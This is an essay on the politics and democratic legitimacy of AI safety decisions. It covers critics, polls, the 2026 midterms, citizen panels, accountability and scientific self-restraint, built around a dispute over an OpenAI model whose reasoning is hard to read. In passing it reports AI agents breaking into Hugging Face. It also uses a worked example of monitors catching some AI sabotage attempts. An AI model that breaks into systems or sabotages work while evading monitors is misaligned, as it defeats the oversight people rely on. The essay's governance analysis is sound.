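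The objection about future people doesn't apply to researchers who fear for people already alive, and neither does Cremer and Kemp's complaint about unusual morality. Müller and Spielkamp also say that distant risks suit AI companies because such risks threaten neither business models nor investors' returns. Their claim has become harder to believe since Anthropic postponed its main training run for safety reasons and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by 2026 losing control of an AI system was also a present harm.

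### Whether distant risks displace present harms

To show that talk of extinction displaces action on present harms, a critic must show that people would have done more about those harms without that talk, not just that the two get unequal attention.

Some evidence supports this claim. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that AI companies were investing in long-term safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had spent $336 million on AI safety. They also report that a fellowship it paid for placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

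None of these examples shows what would have happened otherwise. The companies may have cut those teams to save money. Dustin Moskovitz gives to AI safety because he fears a disaster, and there is little reason to think he would have given the same sum to research on discrimination. Katz's case is more suggestive, because a senator's office has only a few people who work on technology and they can't study everything. But it shows only that one funder helped him get access, not what he did with it or what Heinrich neglected as a result.

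The best direct test concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, who were shown news headlines about AI and then asked about their worries. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more worried about immediate harms overall. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. The experiments did not measure how ministers or foundations divide their time and money, and years of headlines may have effects that a few headlines do not.

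Lawmakers don't always have to choose, either. In the autumn of 2025, California enacted its law on the most advanced models and, within weeks, another to protect children and suicidal users of companion chatbots.

In *AI safety for everyone*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the related assumption that safety research is mainly about extinction. They reviewed several hundred mostly peer-reviewed papers and found much work on practical problems in existing systems, such as making models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs and explaining how they reach their answers. But this breadth depends partly on which papers they counted as safety research. A count of papers also can't show who gets funding or whom ministers listen to, and the best-connected part of the field publishes much of its work outside journals.

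Displacement is therefore plausible where money and staff are scarce, but critics haven't shown that it happens generally. Their complaint about who sets the agenda doesn't depend on displacement, because even if work on every present harm had enough funding, the people harmed by AI would still have had little part in deciding what counts as safe.

### Why one concession won't satisfy all three

If the safety community spent half its money on discrimination and working conditions, it would address much of Müller and Spielkamp's criticism but not Andreessen's. His manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies alongside "existential risk". If the community instead stopped asking for laws, accelerationists would be pleased, but ethics critics would lose allies in their effort to regulate the same companies.

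A promise never to restrict open weights would please open-source advocates and many accelerationists. Ethics critics are divided on it, because open models let them examine bias without a company's permission but also let anyone make fake pornography of a classmate. Gebru and Torres's remedy is the hardest to combine with the others, because they oppose general-purpose models no matter who has access to them.

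The community could partly answer all three objections by pressing companies to publish more about how their models work. Open-source developers and ethics researchers could examine the models more closely, and customers could make better-informed choices. But people who knew exactly how Astra worked would still disagree about whether customers, developers or legislators should decide if OpenAI may sell it.

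### Ngo's argument about power

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the safety community provokes some of this opposition. He called it "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, and favours job applicants who share its worries. Some of its members think nobody else will act in time, so gaining power looks to them like a duty.

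Ngo argued that outsiders judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it, because they can't see motives and selfish people also claim to act for the common good. He said they resist a proposal when it would give power to the group behind it, and gave the criticism of billionaire donors and the rise of open-source accelerationism as examples. He advised the AI safety community to put more work into informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also wanted it to care more about whether decision-makers were competent and less about whether they already shared its fears. In his view, people who think it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will end up trying to control everybody else.

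Readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. Others doubted that the community seeks more power than, say, environmentalists do, and Ngo hadn't measured whether it does. It also matters who would hold the power, because a researcher who persuades Congress to regulate AI gains much less of it than one who persuades companies to let her do the regulating.

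A simpler explanation for much of the resistance is that safety rules cost companies money. If people mainly resist private power, they should object least when the community works in public and leaves the decision to elected officials. But SB 1047 went through public hearings and two elected chambers, and it met some of the fiercest opposition the community has faced. That favours the simpler explanation, though one bill can't settle the question, and some of its opponents did complain about the influence of the safety groups behind it.

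### What backlash has changed

Critics clearly changed the text of SB 1047. For instance, legislators narrowed the duty to shut models down after open-source developers explained why they couldn't comply with it. It is harder to tell whether critics caused the veto. Newsom heard from technology companies, investors and members of Congress who opposed the bill, but he said he vetoed it because it regulated the wrong models. The law he signed in 2025 was closer to what companies would accept, which suggests that the opposition had a lasting effect.

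President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and made Sacks his adviser on AI. Accelerationists wanted this large change in policy. But new presidents often revoke orders from a predecessor of the other party, so it is unclear how much of the change was a reaction to the safety community.

The effects of the backlash against the AI industry's political spending are easier to trace. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the campaign against Bores angered OpenAI's employees. The investor Ron Conway said he would not give to the network again. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics after criticism from both parties. This weakened the AI safety community's opponents, but it doesn't mean the community had become more popular.

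There is much less evidence of an effect on research. Safety researchers may have avoided some subjects, or described their work as "security" to make it more acceptable to politicians, but this is mostly conjecture. Britain did rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute seems to have stayed interested in alignment, since some of its staff co-wrote the paper on monitorability that appeared five months later.

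## What polls, elections and citizen panels can authorise

Nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. A researcher who wants companies to keep AI reasoning readable could cite that figure as proof that the public agrees with her. An accelerationist could reply, probably correctly, that hardly any of those people have heard of recurrent depth. They would be disagreeing about what the public has authorised, which depends on how the public was asked.

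### What Americans tell pollsters

In a September 2026 survey, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and just as many want it to protect workers.

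Other polls have found similar views. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 per cent of respondents say the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports for Fox News that 40 per cent of registered voters polled in May 2026 called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37 per cent called it very urgent.

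The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for this, so its poll would be weak evidence on its own, but pollsters who don't campaign on the issue got similar answers. People still hold these opinions even if donors helped to spread them, as David Sacks claims.

It is less clear how many people fear the disaster that most worries the safety community. People may want AI kept under human control because they fear extinction or because a program once denied them a loan. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control when asked which worries them more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in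 ten adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. This shows strong support for human oversight of how AI is used, but not for any particular way of designing it.

The answers a poll offers can also change its result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI (*AI Topline*, 2026). The federal government got 52 per cent and the states 15 per cent, and a third weren't sure. A Fox News poll let voters choose the technology industry as well. The industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by the states with 26 per cent, Congress with 24 per cent and the president with 11 per cent, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The two polls questioned different groups at different times, so the choice of answers may not explain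 the whole gap. But a company could cite the first to show that the public wants federal regulation, and the second to show that more voters would leave AI to the industry than to Congress.

### From wanting safer AI to choosing an architecture

Most of AP-NORC's respondents thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers, limit harm to the environment and make the economy grow, and about half thought the same of promoting innovation, but they did not have to choose between these goals. A company deciding whether to use recurrent depth can't fully meet them all. It has to accept either a less readable model or a less capable one, and the poll doesn't show which the respondents would have preferred.

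A pollster could ask about recurrent depth, but the answers would mean very little. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. They weren't necessarily lying, because many people asked about something unfamiliar will work out a reasonable answer from the words in the question. Most people might approve of recurrent depth if the question called it "a way of making AI more efficient", but most would probably want it banned if the question called it "a way for AI to think in secret".

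Choosing a design that meets a goal also takes technical judgement. Ryan Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki both want AI under human control but disagree about recurrent depth, so a poll in which 80 per cent of people want human control too can't settle their argument.

Polls are still useful for refuting a politician who claims that nobody outside a few research groups wants safety rules, and they give a legislature a good reason to hold hearings. But respondents have usually spent less than a minute on each question and will never have to defend their answers. They haven't agreed to be bound by the result or asked anyone to act for them.

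### The midterm elections of November 2026

Elections give people the right to act for others. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Many of the winners had attacked the AI industry, and some now claim a mandate to regulate it. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, calling the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

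There is little evidence that AI decided the election. NPR reports that frustration with the cost of living and perceived corruption defined the campaign. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. Voters therefore had a definite opinion about AI, but few chose a candidate because of it.

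Data centres, the huge buildings that house the computers AI runs on, mattered more. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that most ballots had no question about regulating them. But the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line opposition in their platforms. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building one in their community. The side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them.

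These are real decisions by voters on a question about AI, and Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But the voters were not deciding how AI reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their community. When the researchers asked for reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent electricity and water bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. People can vote against a data centre because of its noise without having any view on how many times data should pass through a model's layers.

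The same researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for differences in party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidates' opinion of data centres.

### What a victory authorises

Voters have to choose between whole candidates. Suppose one candidate promises to lower medical bills and to ban AI models with unreadable reasoning, and her opponent rejects both ideas. Out of 100 voters, 55 choose her because of the medical bills, although 35 of these dislike the ban. The other 45 choose her opponent, and 30 of them dislike the ban too. She wins by ten votes, yet

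35 + 30 = 65

of the 100 voters oppose one of her two main promises. The election result alone can't tell her this. The real Democratic victory raises the same problem on a larger scale. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes a coalition united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

Representatives can still have the right to decide a question when voters have given them no mandate for a particular answer. Voters elect them partly to deal with questions that never came up in the campaign, such as unexpected wars and epidemics. The new Congress could hold hearings on AI architecture and pass a law that hardly any candidate had mentioned, and the law would be legitimate if members had listened to both sides and voters could remove them afterwards. A member would be entitled to vote for readable reasoning, but she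 would be wrong to claim that voters had already chosen it.

The president is also elected, and he can veto bills that Congress passes. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. The AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI, but public opinion doesn't remove his veto or enact the safety rules that people support.

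Some politicians have taken up a much larger question than architecture: whether anyone may build AI far more capable than people. Until now, companies have mostly settled this by trying to build it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a matter for legislators. A bill authorises nothing until a legislature passes it, but its sponsors publicly back a proposal that opponents can attack and voters can punish them for, a risk that people answering a poll don't take. Even if such a ban became law, it wouldn't settle the dispute over Astra, because a company could use recurrent depth in a model well short of superintelligence, and a model that reasoned in perfect English might one day exceed any limit that legislators set.

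An American election cannot authorise a decision for people in other countries. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and their interests differ from other people's. Slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the US government to compete with China on AI, an aim that a voter in India or Brazil may not share.

### What AI companies have asked the public

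A *citizen panel* is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot or quota, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Unlike an election, it can deal with one question at a time, and its members have time to learn about that question, which poll respondents don't. Several AI companies have tried something similar.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI because Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Participants wrote statements online and voted on each other's, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Researchers merged the popular statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's, and trained a small research model on it. The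 model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was about as capable.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic later used one of the clauses, on respect for people with disabilities, in training a model that it released. The exercise therefore changed a product, though only slightly.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, which also began in 2023, gave $100,000 each to ten teams out of nearly 1,000 that applied. The teams built and tested ways of consulting people about how AI should behave, but none of OpenAI's own decisions depended on the results.

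Meta's Community Forum on generative AI came closer to a real citizen panel. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing material, discussed it in small groups online and questioned experts, and the organisers surveyed them before and after. The topics included whether a chatbot should act like a human and remember a user's past conversations. Meta published the results but had not committed to following them, and outsiders can't easily trace any feature of its chatbots to the forum.

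Later projects have kept to similar questions. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to controversial questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. The Stanford lab organised another forum in 2025, on AI agents, for a group of companies including Meta and Cohere. Anthropic instead had its own staff write Claude's new and much longer constitution of January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments.

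These projects asked the public how a model should behave towards the person using it, which people can judge from experience. None asked about training methods or architecture. A chatbot can be polite, fair and respectful of people with disabilities whether it reasons in English or in lists of numbers, so a company that followed every recommendation from these panels would still be free to build a model that nobody could monitor.

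### How much power the panels received

Ovadya and his co-authors propose a scale for grading such exercises, which they call the Democracy Levels. It runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much power a company or government has handed over. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their own illustration is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the scale fits readable reasoning just as well:

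| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | OpenAI chooses an architecture by itself |
| 1 | Advises, when asked | A panel tells OpenAI how readable it wants the reasoning to be |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance | The panel sets a minimum standard, which OpenAI can reject only on listed grounds |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | OpenAI has to meet the standard if it is feasible |
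| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever a planned model would be harder to monitor |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | A set of public bodies, with checks on one another, governs the whole subject |

On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI reached level 1, because Anthropic chose the question, decided how to turn the answers into principles, and picked the clause it used in a released model. Meta's forum and OpenAI's work on the Model Spec were also at level 1, since both companies kept the right to ignore what they heard. Democratic Inputs barely reached level 1, because the ten teams had no decision to advise on. OpenAI's choice of Astra's architecture was at level 0.

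A higher level isn't always better. The framework has a separate checklist for the quality of a process, which includes whether participants are representative and well informed and whether outsiders could manipulate the process. Making a panel's decision binding would be a mistake if the panel had heard only from OpenAI's lobbyists. The levels also don't measure how much a subject matters. A company could let a panel make binding decisions about a chatbot's jokes and make every other decision itself.

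Two of the paper's authors work at Meta, and several others belong to organisations that run or promote public deliberation, so they stand to benefit if companies want more of it. The paper's scale is still useful, partly because it makes the companies' record, including Meta's, look modest.

### Consultations that change very little

Governments have done no better with the traditional method of publishing a document and inviting comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three such consultations. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, the United States received 326 on open-weight models, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for adopting AI ethically. That is about 19 responses per million people in Australia and roughly one per million in the United States and Colombia.

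The few people who responded were not representative of the public, least of all in Colombia, where academics submitted 42 of the 73 responses and only one came from someone the researchers classed as a private individual. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely. More seriously, Aaronson and Moreno found that officials gave little sign of having used the responses. A few hundred good arguments can improve a policy, but people who get no reply can't tell whether anyone read theirs.

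A government may also do what commenters want for reasons of its own. In the American consultation, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency recommended against restricting them for the time being. Without a published explanation of which arguments changed its mind, nobody outside the agency can know whether the comments influenced it or it was already inclined to make that recommendation.

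In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why consultation so often ends this way. They examined 22 documents about three American systems: software that scores families for the risk of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a network of police cameras in Detroit; and Oakland's rules on buying surveillance technology. They argue that officials record public participation in forms that suit the institution, such as attendance figures and coded lists of concerns. Officials can list a request for a clearer privacy notice, but they leave out a demand not to install the cameras because it doesn't fit the format. They can still truthfully report that they consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap".

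According to Pandey and Saxena, Detroit documented a full process of participation that produced no change. Oakland's residents did better because an ordinance gave them a legal role before the city bought anything. However, the ordinance contained an exception for urgent circumstances that its supporters saw as a loophole. Pandey and Saxena chose their three cases to illustrate different sides of their theory, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. Official documents also can't show what residents changed through a private conversation or a threat to vote against the mayor.

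Panels can have large effects when an institution with authority has to act on their advice. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population spent several weekends in 2016 and 2017 discussing abortion, and recommended removing the country's near-total ban from the constitution. A parliamentary committee took up their recommendations. Parliament then approved the change, as did about 66 per cent of voters in a 2018 referendum, and it became law. In France, a panel of 150 citizens had only President Macron's promise to pass on its 149 proposals on climate change "without filter". He rejected three of them and weakened many others.

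### A panel on readable reasoning

Panel members couldn't sensibly decide how many times data should pass through a model's layers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how groups can make choices about AI, accepts that the details of an architecture are usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but points out that people can have preferences about the properties an architecture affects, such as how well anyone can explain what a model does. A panel can therefore decide how much capability to give up for readable reasoning and leave engineers to work out which designs comply.

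Take the two invented designs from earlier: an older one whose monitor catches 95 out of every 100 attempts at sabotage, and a newer one that completes 10 per cent more research tasks but whose monitor catches only 80. A congressional committee could choose 100 people by lot, matched to the population by age, sex, education and region, and ask them:

*A new design lets an AI model complete 10 per cent more research tasks, but makes its reasoning harder to read. Out of every 100 attempts at sabotage, how many must a monitor still catch before a company may use the design?*

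The committee could repeat the question for gains of 30 and 100 per cent, since people may accept more risk for a greater benefit. Members should also be able to answer that nobody should build such models, or that companies should decide. If the organisers left out these options, they would fall into Pandey and Saxena's trap by ruling out the most fundamental objections before the panel met.

The choice of witnesses matters as much as the question. The panel should hear from people on both sides of the Astra dispute. A medical researcher could describe what a 10 per cent gain would do for patients, and a security specialist could describe the damage a successful act of sabotage might do. A critic like Timnit Gebru could argue that companies shouldn't be building general-purpose models at all. All witnesses should disclose who pays them, because many safety researchers depend on the same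 donor and many of the other experts work for AI companies. The opposing witnesses should write the briefing together and mark where they disagree. The panel should also be able to call witnesses the committee didn't think of.

Companies keep their architectures secret, so the committee could require them to show their designs to a few independent engineers bound by confidentiality. The engineers would tell the panel whether the companies' claims were accurate.

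After the hearings, each member writes down at least how many attempts in every 100 a monitor must catch for her to accept the design in return for a 10 per cent gain. Suppose the median answer is 90. A company could then use a design whose monitor misses ten attempts in every 100, twice as many as the older design misses. The newer design catches only 80, so it fails. Another design with recurrent depth might catch 92 and pass, without any panel member having to vote on recurrent depth.

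The committee should promise in advance to answer within, say, 60 days, and to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation. It could also agree to propose the panel's standard as law unless it found one of a few defects listed beforehand, such as the lack of a reliable test for sabotage. That would put the panel at level 2 in its dealings with the committee, though Congress as a whole could still vote the standard down. The standard should also lapse after about two years, because the designs, the monitors and the evidence will have changed by then.

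### How much 100 people can speak for

A panel of 100 is a poor instrument for measuring public opinion. If members are a simple random sample and opinion is about evenly divided, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) ≈ 0.98 / √n

where *n* is the number of people. For 100 people this gives 0.098, or about 10 percentage points, and for 1,000 people it gives 0.031, or about 3 points. If 58 members of the small panel favour a strict standard, support among the whole population could be anything from about 48 to 68 per cent, so nobody could even claim a majority. If 58 per cent of a panel of 1,000 favoured it, the range would be about 55 to 61 per cent.

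Real surveys have somewhat larger margins of error than the formula gives. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults in May 2026 and reported a margin of 3.8 points, where the formula gives 2.9, because pollsters have to weight the answers to make up for the kinds of people they failed to reach. For the 219 respondents who belonged to neither party, the margin was 8.7 points. Non-response is a worse problem for panels, because most people invited to give up several weekends decline, and those who accept may differ from the rest in ways that nobody can correct for.

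A panel could have 1,000 members, and Meta's forum had more, but an ordinary poll is cheaper if the organisers only want to know what the public already thinks. A panel is worth its cost because its members learn something and have to give each other reasons. Suppose that 80 of a panel's 100 members wanted the strictest standard at the start and only 45 did at the end. Their first answers would resemble a poll's, and the change would suggest that many of them hadn't known the drawbacks of the strictest standard. It might also mean that one witness was a better speaker than the others, so the panel should hear from several witnesses on each side and the organisers should publish the recordings.

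The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a harder objection to citizen panels in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). By the end of the hearings, the members no longer think like the people they were chosen to represent. Those people haven't heard the evidence and can't vote the members out. If they have to accept the panel's conclusion, they are deferring blindly to 100 strangers, and it makes little difference that the strangers are ordinary people rather than experts.

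Her objection is convincing against a panel that has the last word. It is much weaker against one that publicly advises a legislature, because the rest of the country can read the panel's reasons, argue with them, and vote out legislators who follow them. A company can't take the legislature's place, because the public never gave it any authority to share with a panel. If OpenAI set up the same panel and voluntarily adopted its standard of 90 out of 100, it could drop the standard a week later, whereas it would have a duty to meet the standard if Congress made it law.

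## How steering can be held to account

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) describes accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they haven't. If OpenAI promised to meet a standard for readable reasoning and dropped it a week later, its customers could complain, but OpenAI would not be accountable to them, because they couldn't make the company explain itself or penalise it for a bad explanation.

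Anyone who calls a group accountable should be able to say who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequence. A researcher at an AI company answers to her manager for how she does her job, and can be fired for doing it badly. A foundation that publishes an annual report explains its work, but it isn't accountable to its readers, because they can do nothing if they dislike the report.

Accountability applies after someone has acted. Grant and Keohane treat an American president's veto as a check because it stops a bill before it becomes law, whereas impeachment holds a president to account for something he has already done. Fear of punishment can deter people in advance, but punishing a company after it has lost control of an AI system won't help anyone much, so irreversible choices need checks as well as accountability.

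People also disagree about who is entitled to an answer. On the *delegation* view, powerful people should answer to whoever gave them their power, while on the *participation* view they should answer to the people their decisions affect. Officials at the World Bank think that campaigners answer to nobody, and campaigners think the Bank is unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the poor people its projects affect. Similarly, in the Astra dispute, OpenAI's executives could rightly say that they answer to a board and that nobody appointed Ryan Greenblatt, and Greenblatt could rightly say that OpenAI doesn't answer to the outsiders Astra might harm.

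### Who can penalise funders, researchers and companies

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each one now constrains the people who influence AI design.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the penalty | Safety funders | Safety researchers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Bosses | Strong for staff, absent for the donor | Strong for employees | Strong below the top |
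| Supervisory | An organisation that oversees another | Weak | Weak | Weak, but growing in some states |
| Fiscal | Whoever provides the budget | Absent for donors spending their own money | Strong for grantees | Weak |
| Legal | Courts | Mostly tax and fraud law | Mostly contracts and secrecy | Moderate |
| Market | Investors and customers | Absent | Weak | Strong, mainly over profits |
| Peer | Similar people or organisations | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
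| Public reputation | Peers and the public | Weak | Moderate | Strong for famous brands |

Donors face the least outside control of the three groups. The English Parliament gained power in the seventeenth century partly because the king needed its money. Dustin Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving from his own fortune, so nobody can refuse him a budget. His staff answer to him, which keeps them faithful to his aims but gives outsiders no say in those aims.

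Researchers are much easier to punish, but the people who punish them mostly have interests of their own. OpenAI used hierarchical accountability when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and former colleagues reportedly became afraid to talk to outsiders. Making researchers more accountable to their employers could therefore mean that the public learns less about how companies build AI.

Peers and the public can discipline researchers without that drawback, but they often do so late. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that an oil rig Shell wanted to sink in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. After a campaign that badly hurt Shell's reputation, Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's lower figure. Grant and Keohane think weak formal accountability matters less for campaign groups than for states, because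 campaigners depend on being believed, but that it matters more as a group gets stronger. METR, with its new money and its staff inside Anthropic, is a good example of a group that is getting stronger.

Companies face the most accountability mechanisms, but few of these protect outsiders. Customers can boycott a well-known brand, as they did with Nike over sweatshops, if they find out what the company has done. Shareholders have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the company at other people's expense. Anthropic's shareholders would also find it hard to object effectively, since its founders control a majority of the votes.

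### Four fields that tried to restrain themselves

The most famous precedent comes from molecular biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. The group consulted very few people first. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They recommended resuming most of the work with safety precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health adopted this approach in its rules for the research it funded.

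Until then any scientist could have ignored the request, though few seem to have. The wider public got a chance to refuse only later, and only in some places. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to investigate. The board heard from scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

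In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object to treating Asilomar as a model, because scientists chose the questions as well as the answers. The organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The meeting was also little help in later arguments about planting genetically modified crops in open fields. This criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree within four days. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research since, and the government relaxed its rules as evidence of safety came in.

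Geoengineering researchers at Harvard did more to get outside advice, and that advice stopped them. Their project, SCoPEx, was meant to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere, to learn whether such particles could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee, whose members were all based in the United States. The team then planned a first flight from northern Sweden to test the balloon without releasing anything.

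The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, wrote in February 2021 that nobody had consulted them. It also objected that the technology could have catastrophic effects and weaken the effort to cut emissions. The Council could not veto the flight, but the Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, cancelled it in March. The advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any dust. A year after the cancelled flight, a start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without consulting anyone. The objectors had stopped the researchers who were willing to listen. They may still have been right, because although two kilograms of dust would not have hurt them, their complaint was about where the research was leading.

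Broad opposition to heritable gene editing did not stop one scientist from doing it. In 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings against editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The participants were mostly scientists, ethicists and lawyers, and nobody had the job of finding out whether society agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none warned the public in time.

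A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists proposed that countries suspend heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then allow particular uses only after public notice and debate. National laws already imposed many of these restrictions. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it.

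The most recent case began much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a *mirror bacterium* would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They recommended that nobody make one unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. They thought making one would take at least a decade.

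Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves, including the chemist Kate Adamala, who gave it up. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning so that others could check for mistakes, and asked governments, funders and the public to join the discussion. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The warning was not binding, so researchers and funders could refuse to follow it. Some chemists still dispute where research should stop, because mirror molecules that fall well short of a living cell could make useful drugs.

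Outsiders had the most effect when their objections reached someone who could say no, such as a city council or the owner of a launch site. Consultation also did less harm to the work when it started early. A dangerous bacterium that is ten years away leaves plenty of time to consult people, whereas people heard about recurrent depth in Astra only when OpenAI was about to release it. But this comparison makes the biologists look better than it should, because most of them had only a grant or a line of research to lose, while an AI company that gives up a better design may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

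### Giving outsiders a way to object

When a company runs a consultation, it usually picks the question. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people therefore also need *contestability*, the ability to challenge decisions that don't serve the public interest, whether or not anyone asked for their opinion. They say this requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that there are independent sources of information.

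The Saami Council's objection met all of these conditions. The Saami already had an organisation that could write the letter. Harvard depended on a Swedish company that could refuse. And the researchers had talked about their plans openly enough for people to oppose them.

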